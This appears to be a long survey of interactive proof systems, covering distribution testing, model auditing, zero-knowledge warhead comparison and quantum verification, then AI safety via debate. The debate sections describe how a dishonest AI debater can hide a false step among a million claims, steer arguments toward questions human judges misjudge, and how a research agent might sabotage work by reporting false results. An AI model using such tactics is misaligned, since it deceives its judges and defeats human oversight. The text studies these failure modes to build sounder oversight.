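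The same reader pointed out that a very low overall error rate may not protect a narrow question. Suppose an oracle is used to determine whether programs eventually halt, and it may be wrong about a tiny fraction of them. The answers relevant to one particular program could all fall within that fraction. Robustness therefore has to refer to the answers a computation uses, and these must not all depend on the same misconception. Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine evidence with correlated errors.

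## Proof protocols for data sets and physical objects

In the contract and molecule examples, the verifier learned about the world only from an oracle's answers. For some claims, the verifier can examine the data or object directly, for instance by sampling records from a population or aiming a neutron beam at an object. Researchers have designed proof protocols for such claims, and each relies on physical assumptions as well as mathematics.

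### Claims about an unknown distribution

Suppose a company says the visits to its website come evenly from a million users. An advertiser can sample some visits but cannot examine them all. Statisticians treat each visit as a random draw from an unknown distribution over N possible users. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began the study of interactive proofs for such claims. The prover knows the whole distribution, while the verifier can only draw samples from it. As with inputs too long to read, soundness covers only distributions far from having the claimed property.

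Without a prover, it takes on the order of N/log N samples to estimate how many different items a distribution contains, or how far it is from uniform. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, showed that a verifier with an untrusted prover needs only about √N, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the desired accuracy. If N is a trillion, N/log N is about 25 billion and √N is a million. A simplified version of their protocol works as follows:

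1. The verifier draws about √N samples and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover labels each sampled item with its approximate probability.
3. The verifier draws fresh samples and counts, for each label, how many of them match an item from the first batch.
4. It rejects if a count is far from what the labels imply.
5. It checks that the distribution is no more spread out than the labels imply.

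A prover who halves every probability will fail in step 4, because the verifier sees twice as many matches as expected. But a dishonest prover can give common and rare items the same label so that the errors cancel. Suppose half the visits really come from 333,000 frequent users and the other half from a million occasional users, who each visit a third as often. Two random visits then have about a one-in-a-million chance of coming from the same user, the same as with a million equally active users.

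Step 5 catches this cheat by checking entropy, the usual measure of spread, which is about 0.21 bits higher for the real visits than for the claimed ones. Herman and Rothblum prove that any mislabelling that passes step 4 makes the claimed entropy too low. The verifier uses the trick from the graph protocol. It secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a hash of some fresh samples or a random string, then asks which it sent. A powerful prover can usually tell if the entropy is as low as claimed, but if the entropy is higher, the two look nearly alike and the prover has to guess.

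No protocol for these quantities can use far fewer than √N samples. Until an item appears twice, samples from a distribution spread evenly over all N items look just like samples from one spread evenly over a random half of them. Proving that a distribution is *not* uniform is much easier. The verifier secretly draws an item from either the unknown distribution or a uniform one, shows it to the prover, and asks which distribution it came from. If the unknown distribution covers only half the items, the prover can be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% if it is uniform. A few dozen rounds are enough to tell these rates apart.

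### Who draws the samples

All these results assume that the verifier's samples come from the real distribution. If the company supplies the "random" visits, it can make them up to fit its claim, and every check will pass. Herman and Rothblum (2024) note in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* that verification is impossible without any access to the distribution.

The prover must also label the first batch before it learns anything about the second. Otherwise it could see which items will match and choose labels that produce the expected counts. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023), which studies a related model, explicitly assumes that the prover does not know the verifier's samples or queries.

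Secret coins matter more here than in ordinary interactive proofs, where public coins can replace them. Chiesa and Gur proved that in a public-coin proof about a distribution, the number of samples times the number of bits exchanged must be at least roughly the number of samples needed without a prover. They also found a property that a verifier with secret coins can check using a constant number of samples and exchanging about log N bits, whereas testing it without a prover takes about √N samples.

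Sending samples to an untrusted prover may expose personal data. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, require that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any conversation by at most a factor of about 1 + ε, for small ε. If ε is of order 1/√s for s samples (about 0.01 for 10,000 samples), secret coins no longer help in two-message proofs, although they do help if the privacy requirement is very loose.

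Later protocols cover more properties or need fewer samples. Herman and Rothblum's 2024 argument system works for any property that a program can check in polynomial time from a full description of the distribution, such as having a single peak. It still takes about √N samples and is only computationally sound, because it relies on collision-resistant hash functions. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025), the verifier can request samples from a subset of its choice, such as visits from one city. According to Du and colleagues, the number of samples grows only as a power of log N. But the verifier has to trust whoever carries out these more complicated requests.

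### Checking a learned model

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who offers a trained model to a buyer. The buyer can test the model on labelled examples, and if it is right on 80% of 1,600 random ones, its true accuracy is probably within two percentage points of that. But the buyer cannot tell from this test whether 80% is the best that a model of this kind can do, or whether the seller saved money on data and training.

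Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* how a prover could convince a verifier that a model's error is close to the lowest possible in a given class. The verifier should reject a model that is much worse, and it should need far fewer examples than it would to train a model itself.

One protocol covers functions that combine a few simple patterns. The prover can get labels for inputs of its choice, while the verifier has only random labelled examples. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that the verifier asks the prover to get labels for a set of inputs, including some whose labels the verifier already knows. The verifier will therefore probably catch a prover who falsifies many answers.

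But Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class of functions for which checking a model takes about as many examples as learning one.

The buyer's examples must have correct labels and come from the situations in which the buyer will use the model. A hospital that tests a diagnostic model on adults learns little about how well it works for children. Labels can be the main expense, since a specialist's diagnosis may cost much more than a scan. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* therefore counts samples and labels separately.

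### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A disarmament treaty may require a country to show that the objects it dismantles are real nuclear warheads. Measurements could show this but might reveal secret designs. A device that displays only "valid" or "invalid" would hide the measurements, but the host country could tamper with it and the inspector could use it to spy. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a protocol in which nobody records a sensitive image of the warhead.

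It can use detectors made of gel with tiny superheated droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain, so the counts from two exposures add up. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe an inspection in these steps:

1. The inspector selects a reference warhead, for example from a deployed missile. The host says that the other items are identical to it.
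2. Out of the inspector's sight, the host preloads one set of detectors for each item with the negative of a warhead's neutron image. If a detector would show 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the beam and 700 with a warhead in the way, the host preloads it with 500.
3. The inspector chooses an angle and a neutron energy. The host brings the detector sets for that choice, and the inspector assigns them to the items at random.
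4. They expose each item to the neutron beam, with its detectors behind it. Both sides measure the strength of the beam.
5. They count the bubbles. If an item matches its preload, every detector shows about 1,200.

A flat image contains no information about the warhead, and the random variation in its neutron counts must not contain any either. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose spread depends only on its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. A total of 700 + 500 therefore varies in the same way as 900 + 300, and the inspector could have generated such numbers on their own.

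A fake passes if the host has preloaded the detectors used on it to match the fake. But the host does not know which set of detectors the inspector will use for which item. With one reference item and one inspected item, the inspector swaps the sets half the time, and after a swap both images show the difference. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

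For n items, let β be the largest probability that a mismatch goes unnoticed. A cheating host escapes detection with probability at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n). For n = 10 and β = 0.1, this bound is 19%, and three independent rounds reduce it to about 0.7%. A host who is caught may also reveal secrets, because the image is no longer flat.

The value of β depends on physics. No theorem guarantees that every fake warhead produces a different neutron image, whereas sum-check relies on a theorem that two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. Philippe and colleagues assume that for any object that differs significantly from the reference, there is some angle and energy at which the test reveals the difference with probability at least 1 − β, but the inspector still has to choose that angle and energy.

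Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood, using seven detectors, one angle and one neutron energy. For each arrangement of cubes, they added up ten exposures, with a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The table shows how far the totals were from flat, using a statistic that averages 7 for a genuine item.

| Object under the hood | Deviation from flat | Chance of such a deviation for a genuine item |
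|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | 133 and 88 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

An inspector who rejects any result that a genuine item has less than a 5% chance of producing would catch the last fake, but would also reject one in 20 genuine items. With a limit of 1%, the fake would pass. If the inspector counted four times as many bubbles, the same difference between the objects would produce a deviation of about 50, which a genuine item has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing. The experiment did not include nuclear materials, and Philippe and colleagues say that tests with them are still needed.

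The protocol also requires a genuine reference item, because it shows only that the items match. If the reference is fake, identical fakes pass every test. The method in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) has the same limitation. It uses lower-energy neutrons and compares each object with a previously authenticated template.

The detectors must also work properly, because any item would pass if they always showed 1,200 bubbles. The inspector therefore chooses which of the host's detectors to use and can take the others home for testing. After the inspection, the two sides clear the bubbles from some of the used detectors and expose them again to check that they work. They must also guard the items throughout so that nobody can swap them.

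### Testing a quantum computer

A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a superposition (a combination) of 0 and 1 until a measurement gives one or the other. In 2018 Zvika Brakerski, Paul Christiano, Urmila Mahadev, Umesh Vazirani and Thomas Vidick presented a test that lets an ordinary (classical) computer check whether a device is quantum.

The test uses a function f that maps exactly two inputs, x₀ and x₁, to each output. Nobody can feasibly find both inputs for any output without a secret key, called a trapdoor. The function is built so that this is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind many SNARGs. One round goes as follows:

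1. The verifier sends f and keeps the trapdoor.
2. The prover applies f to a superposition of all inputs, measures the output y and sends it. This leaves the prover with a superposition of x₀ and x₁.
3. The verifier tosses a coin. It asks either for one of the two inputs or for a nonzero string d that has an even number of 1s in the places where x₀ and x₁ differ.
4. The verifier recovers both inputs with the trapdoor and checks the answer.

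For example, 101 and 110 differ in the last two places, so d = 011 is correct and d = 010 is not. A quantum prover can answer either question by choosing a suitable measurement. A cheating classical prover can pick an input and compute y from it, which lets it always answer the first question. But it has to guess d, so it passes with probability about 3/4.

If a classical program did noticeably better, one could save its state after step 2 and ask it both questions. This would produce an input together with a correct d more often than guessing allows, which is infeasible if LWE is hard. The argument does not apply to a quantum prover, because its measurement irreversibly destroys the superposition.

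*Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) describes a version with only two messages. The verifier sends either a two-to-one function or a one-to-one function that looks the same, and the prover must reply with an output and a string d without further questions. This version needs an additional assumption similar to the one behind extractable hash functions.

*Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) uses the same kind of function to check the result of any efficient quantum computation. The verifier turns the claimed result into a claim that some quantum state has low energy. It can estimate the energy from two kinds of measurement on the qubits, but only the prover can make them. The verifier secretly chooses a kind of measurement for each qubit and sends a one-to-one function for the first kind or a two-to-one function for the second. The prover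 cannot tell the two types of function apart. It links each qubit to an input of its function and sends back the outputs, which commit it to a state. The verifier then either tests this commitment or requests measurements and decodes the results with its trapdoor.

*Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) calls this the first protocol that lets a fully classical verifier check an untrusted quantum computer. The protocol relies on the assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard even for quantum computers.

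### Random numbers from an untrusted device

The Brakerski test can also certify that a device produces fresh random numbers, which a lottery might need. In *On the JPMC/Quantinuum certified quantum randomness demo*, Aaronson points out that the test relies only on standard cryptographic assumptions and that the verifier can check the results in polynomial time. But the test is hard to run on current quantum hardware.

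In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) carried out a protocol with different assumptions. A client sent random circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit quantum computer made by Quantinuum. The computer had to run each circuit once and quickly return the 56 measured bits. The client later used supercomputers to calculate how probable the returned bits were for a random selection of the circuits. The resulting score averages about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and 0 for bits unrelated to the circuits.

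The client collected 30,010 valid results, which took an average of 2.15 seconds each. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit. The score on 1,522 circuits was 0.32, just above the required 0.3. Liu and colleagues concluded that at least 1,297 of the results came from a quantum computer and that the data contained 71,313 bits of randomness, about 4% of all the bits returned. The soundness error was 10⁻⁶ against a cheater with four times Frontier's computing power.

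This figure covers only servers that either run a circuit honestly on a quantum computer or simulate it with the best known classical methods. It also depends on the client having a reliable clock and on nobody having a much faster way to get a high score. Liu and colleagues say that these assumptions and the low output, about one bit per second, limit immediate practical use.

*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that certified randomness cannot be trusted if it rests on extrapolating from small quantum circuits to large ones. This objection is weaker here because the client calculated the score directly for 1,522 full-size circuits. However, the calculation does not rule out a faster classical method.

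In *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, Liu, Niroula and colleagues (November 2025) gave a cheating server much less time. They sent each circuit to a newer Quantinuum machine one layer at a time and withheld the choice of final measurement until the end. Replies arrived 30 milliseconds later on average. The score was 0.586 on circuits with 64 qubits. They counted late replies as zero, so that a server could not improve its score by failing to answer difficult circuits. Because no signal travels faster than light, a device that replies within 30 milliseconds must be within 4,500 km of the client. The computational assumptions have to hold only while the protocol runs, so a faster simulation method discovered later would not make the old random numbers predictable.

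### What the verifier must observe directly

A dishonest prover who controlled everything the verifier saw could invent the data. The verifier therefore needs some contact with the real data source or object, and the prover must not be able to substitute a fake. The advertiser has to sample visits from the real website, and the inspector has to choose the reference warhead and watch the detectors in the beam.

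A quantum computer under test is also the prover, so its replies to fresh challenges are a form of direct contact. They show that some quantum computer took part, but not which one, because a server could forward the challenges to another machine. The time limit restricts how far away that machine can be. Mahadev's protocol does not need to identify the machine, because the result of a computation is the same whichever machine runs it.

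A verifier who cannot be present has to rely on signed results, as in the molecule example. Sampling and measurement cannot check other claims, such as that a contract is fair, so the verifier can rely only on the judgement of people who read the contract.

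## Debate between two opposed AI systems as a proof system

When only people can judge a claim, such as whether a contract is fair, their time is the scarce resource. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person has to decide only one small point. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to train AI systems this way. The rules are simple:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
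2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true, useful information.
4. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains what the other loses.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists every argument for or against each place. A debater who drops one argument for another loses, so the debate follows a single line until it reaches a point the judge can settle. If both sides choose their best arguments, this line is evidence about all the arguments they left out, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

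Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question for each kind of debate, but it is provably true in a setting from complexity theory.

### Why debate still works with an oracle

Suppose a polynomial-time program H replaces the human judge. If one AI system proposes a solution x and H checks it, they can establish any claim in NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the debate can also establish claims of the form "there is an x such that for all y, H accepts". With a polynomial number of turns, it can establish the quantified formulas from Shamir's theorem, which cover all of PSPACE.

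One debater, the defender, chooses the "there is" variables, and the challenger chooses the "for all" variables. The defender can always win if the formula is true, and the challenger can always win if it is false. Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that interactive proofs with a single prover cannot. Irving and colleagues write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

Shamir's theorem achieves the same with a single prover, but its verifier has to evaluate a polynomial at random field elements, which a human oracle cannot do. A debate doesn't need the polynomials because the challenger points out false claims. The judge only has to evaluate H on the 0s and 1s that the debaters have chosen, so if evaluating H involves consulting a lawyer, the lawyer is asked ordinary questions such as "Is clause 3 fair?". The debate theorem relativizes because its proof doesn't depend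 on how the oracle works.

In a debate about prime numbers, the judge has little to do. There are 78,498 primes up to one million. Suppose the defender claims there are 78,499. It must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of these counts will be false. The challenger picks a false count, the defender splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The challenger must know which count is false in every round. If there were only one error, a challenger that guessed would find it with a probability of about one in a million.

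### Cross-examination

Debate is limited to PSPACE because the judge can read only a limited amount. If a computation uses more memory than fits in the transcript, the defender can only describe its intermediate states vaguely, and can later choose whichever interpretation is convenient.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report the same problem in debates between people about physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but the displacement does not increase. The debater could use one meaning to defend the premise and the other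 to defend the inference.

Their remedy is to save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which isn't told which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copy's answers are consistent, they establish one meaning, and the opponent can attack the step that is false under that meaning. If the answers are inconsistent, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

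Copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other resemble the isolated provers in the theorem MIP = NEXP. If a debater answers consistently, its answers form a fixed table, which may be exponentially long. The opponent finds an error in the table, and the judge checks only that part. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

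They also worry that the game may have no equilibrium, because a debater has to agree with its own copies while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move but cannot secretly agree on one. Training on such a game might never converge.

### What debate needs that other proofs do not

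The verifier in an interactive proof needs no help, but the judge in a debate relies on an opponent. To apply the theorem to trained AI systems, one has to assume that:

- training leads both debaters to play close to the optimum of the zero-sum game,
- the honest side is able to find its winning replies,
- the judge decides the last step correctly.

Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, which had worked for Go, would find good strategies and keep them stable. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that their 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game but does not analyse it. They call their own complexity results "analogies only".

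They also require any evidence the debaters reveal to be genuine. Two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater exploits the second assumption, that the honest side can find its winning replies.

Suppose x is the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each. Both debaters can run Rabin's test and see that x is composite, but neither can factor it. The dishonest debater still claims that x is prime, because it has no factor between 2 and its square root. It splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to challenge. If the honest debater could always tell, it could find the factor in about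 1,000 rounds and break a widely used encryption system. If it guesses, it will almost certainly end up at a number that is not a factor, and lose.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real judge, who might learn that factors are hard to find and give little weight to the challenger's failure. But they give a recipe that works much more generally. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

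1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false, so someone who does not know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can support each claim with two more in the same way. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, of which exactly one is false.

A long honest argument can look the same to the judge as one with a hidden flaw. Suppose the defender's argument has a million steps, all correct and all necessary, and a dishonest challenger insists that it contains an error but cannot say where. If a dishonest argument of the same length has one wrong step, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has only a 0.01% chance of finding it. A judge who always sides with the defender in such cases will therefore accept false claims, but always siding with the challenger would mean rejecting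 true ones.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only claims in the class MA. A debater could write out a full proof of any such claim for a verifier to check using coin tosses, so debate would add little. Experts know many things that they could not prove in writing to a layperson, because their confidence comes from experience.

### Writing out every step

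Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making the defender write everything out. A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A researcher writes instructions for it, and some steps require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws. The debate then takes three steps:

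1. The defender carries out the instructions and records every step, with its prediction of what a human expert would say wherever the instructions call for judgement.
2. The challenger points to a step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one question to a human expert.

The challenger can always find an error, because every step is simple enough to check on its own. The honest side needs only slightly more time than the review takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited time. The protocol also covers human experts who do not always give the same answer. In that case, the defender predicts the probability of each answer, and the two debaters toss coins together to select one. If the challenger disputes a probability, the judge asks the expert several times.

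The drawback is the length of the record. A model may have learned a shortcut that takes 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full record would have a million steps. Recording only the shortcut and explaining just the disputed step would take about 2,000 steps in total, but it would bring back the obfuscated arguments problem, because the challenger would have to know which step of the shortcut is wrong.

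The same post suggests letting the challenger pose similar problems in which it has secretly planted a solution. A defender who cannot solve them probably doesn't know the answers to its own subclaims either. This works for only some kinds of problem.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol in which the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version. After the prover has stated its answer and the estimator has given a probability that the claim is true, each round goes as follows:

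1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. If these imply a different probability for the current claim, the prover gains in proportion to the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses if it predicted the opposite.
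4. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among 100, and neither side knows which it is. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and assigns each a 1% chance of being false. The prover will almost certainly continue with a true subclaim, for which the estimator's 99% is off by only one percentage point. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01 percentage points, so this kind of obfuscation gains the prover almost nothing.

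In general, the estimator needs probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any given prover, a suitable estimator exists that is not too much larger than the prover. Their proof builds the estimator by repeatedly finding a discrepancy that the prover could detect and correcting it. Nobody could run this procedure, because every step uses the true answers, and the proof does not show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

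Because 2^(3q) grows so quickly, the theorem is useful only if the prover splits each claim into a handful of subclaims.

### Stable arguments and Barnes's reservation

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose a claim is true because all of its 100 subclaims are true. The estimator first gives the claim a probability of 0, then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. These numbers are consistent, and each subclaim's probability is only one percentage point too low, so the honest prover gains very little by exposing the error.

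Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If a conclusion requires all of 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. If it requires only a majority, and two thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is 4.

With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover who has a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover who answers only a fraction p of questions correctly earns on average at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small error. For ρ = 4 and five levels, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/4,096, so η must be well below that. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is already about 17 million when η is 1/4,096.

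Only the honest prover needs a stable argument. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol may reject it, but a prover still does not benefit from lying. For mathematical claims, where every step must be right, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for computer-checked proofs instead.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

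Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano, commented that she was impressed by the technical work in Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty had always been distinguishing long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge could already be safe by rejecting both. Irving agreed.

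Barnes sees two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, for instance because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. Barnes thinks there are counterexamples, including one from Christiano of a model that has learned to translate a language without any example translations. The second is that a protocol might recognize when debaters understand a subject well enough to find a flaw if there were one. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have no such intuition about where the factors of a large number lie.

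### A limit on how sensitive an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. If the claim is false, at most 49 of them are correct and support it, so a defender who says 66 do must be lying about at least 17. A random check of one of the 66 finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or just over 1/4. But a defender who says 50 do may be lying about only one, and a random check would then find the lie with probability 1/50.

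| Papers said to support the claim | Lies needed if it is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few wrong answers can change a result. To calculate it, one gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights. In the third row, reversing 17 of the 66 answers changes the result, so each gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion requires all 99 subclaims, each has a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 99.

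Li and colleagues put an upper limit ρ on the sensitivity:

1. The defender says whether the claim is true, splits it into subclaims and answers each of them. It loses if these answers do not lead to its original answer under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote.
2. The challenger calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds ρ, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and the defender has to defend its answer in the next round.
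4. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

If the defender's answer to the original claim is wrong, correcting its false answers to the subclaims would change the result. These false answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1. All the answers together have a weight of at most ρ, so the challenger picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds in every later round, so the challenger exposes the false answer in a single run with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

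For ρ = 4 and five rounds, each run has a 1/1,024 chance of catching a lie. An honest defender with a suitable argument wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim. About 4,700 runs catch a lie with 99% probability, and each run requires at most one human judgement. Without the protocol, one would have to search a tree with 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) leaves.

In this protocol, the challenger only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not know which answers are false. For a majority vote, a simple program could do this. In the 2018 protocol the challenger had to find the false half itself, and in prover-estimator debate it has to produce convincing probabilities. This protocol's bound also holds for each question and every strategy of the defender, whereas the bound for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions and requires an estimator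 suited to the particular prover.

As before, the drawback is that true claims fail if they have only fragile arguments. The robustness condition for single-prover proofs is closely related. For example, if a computation tolerates 5% false answers, the corresponding sensitivity is at most 20.

### Why a black-box judge sets a limit

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that nobody can use knowledge of how people reach their answers.

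Suppose the judge's answers make a claim true, and its sensitivity is at least ρ at every point of a tree with d levels. Li and colleagues show that, however a checker chooses m questions, there is a second possible judge that would make the claim false while differing from the first on only a small set of final questions. The checker finds one of these differences with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If it finds none, it sees the same answers with either judge and must reach the same verdict. For ρ = 4 and five levels, the checker must ask at least 820 questions to be right at least 90% of the time with either judge.

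The bound counts the questions an honest challenger asks as well as those the judge asks. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from the judge, but its challenger may have to predict the judge's answer to every question in the tree.

Getting below this limit would require some knowledge of how judgements work. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the methods behind Shamir's theorem to people, but leave open whether a more modest assumption about human judgement would help.

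### How much of a debate the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Suppose the judge would normally run the whole debate through a circuit with a million gates. Instead, the defender writes down every gate's output, and the challenger names one that it considers wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, then the values of its two inputs and its output, 23 bits in total.

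For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads about log₂ m + 3 bits, so for claims of length n, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE. The judge cannot read far fewer, because by reading k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, it can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge must therefore read about 20 bits. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most a few bits.

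Both debaters must know the judge's circuit, and they may have unlimited computing power. Nobody has such a circuit for a human judge. The paper leaves open what happens if the judge is opaque, as people and large language models are, or if the debaters have limited computing power. The number of bits the judge reads also doesn't measure how much judging is involved. Most of the 23 bits only tell the judge where to look, and the challenger has already found the error, which is the hard part.

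### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

The theorems define truth by the judge's answers. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. The prover writes and selects the subclaims, so it could steer the debate towards ones that people misjudge. The estimator would then have to contradict either the judge or its own earlier probabilities.

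Irving answered by comparing a debate with the full computation it stands in for, in which people judge every branch of the tree. Safety requires that this full computation gives a good result and that training by debate leads to the same result. Systematic bias can make the full computation give a bad result, regardless of how well debate works. Irving's example is automated safety research, which many organizations plan to oversee this way even though "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

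The sensitivity limit offers some protection. With 99 papers and a limit of 4, the defender must claim at least 66 supporters, so people would have to misjudge 17 papers before a false claim became completely safe to defend. But the protection weakens as the tree gets deeper. With five levels, the defender needs people to misjudge 17⁵ final questions, or about 1.4 million, which is only 0.015% of all the questions in the tree. Random mistakes at this rate would do no harm, because they would hardly ever fall in the right places. But a defender that knows which questions people get wrong can build its argument so that the mistakes fall where it needs them.

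In practice, a trained model would often judge in place of a person, since Irving and colleagues expected that judging every debate would take too much human time. The model would probably learn people's systematic errors and add some of its own.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument rests on four claims:

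1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays honest after deployment.
4. Its work can tolerate some errors.

Debate theorems apply mainly to the second claim, and even for that claim they assume an accurate judge and debaters with similar abilities. Irving noted in the discussion of prover-estimator debate that a prover much stronger than the estimator may find arguments the estimator cannot rebut.

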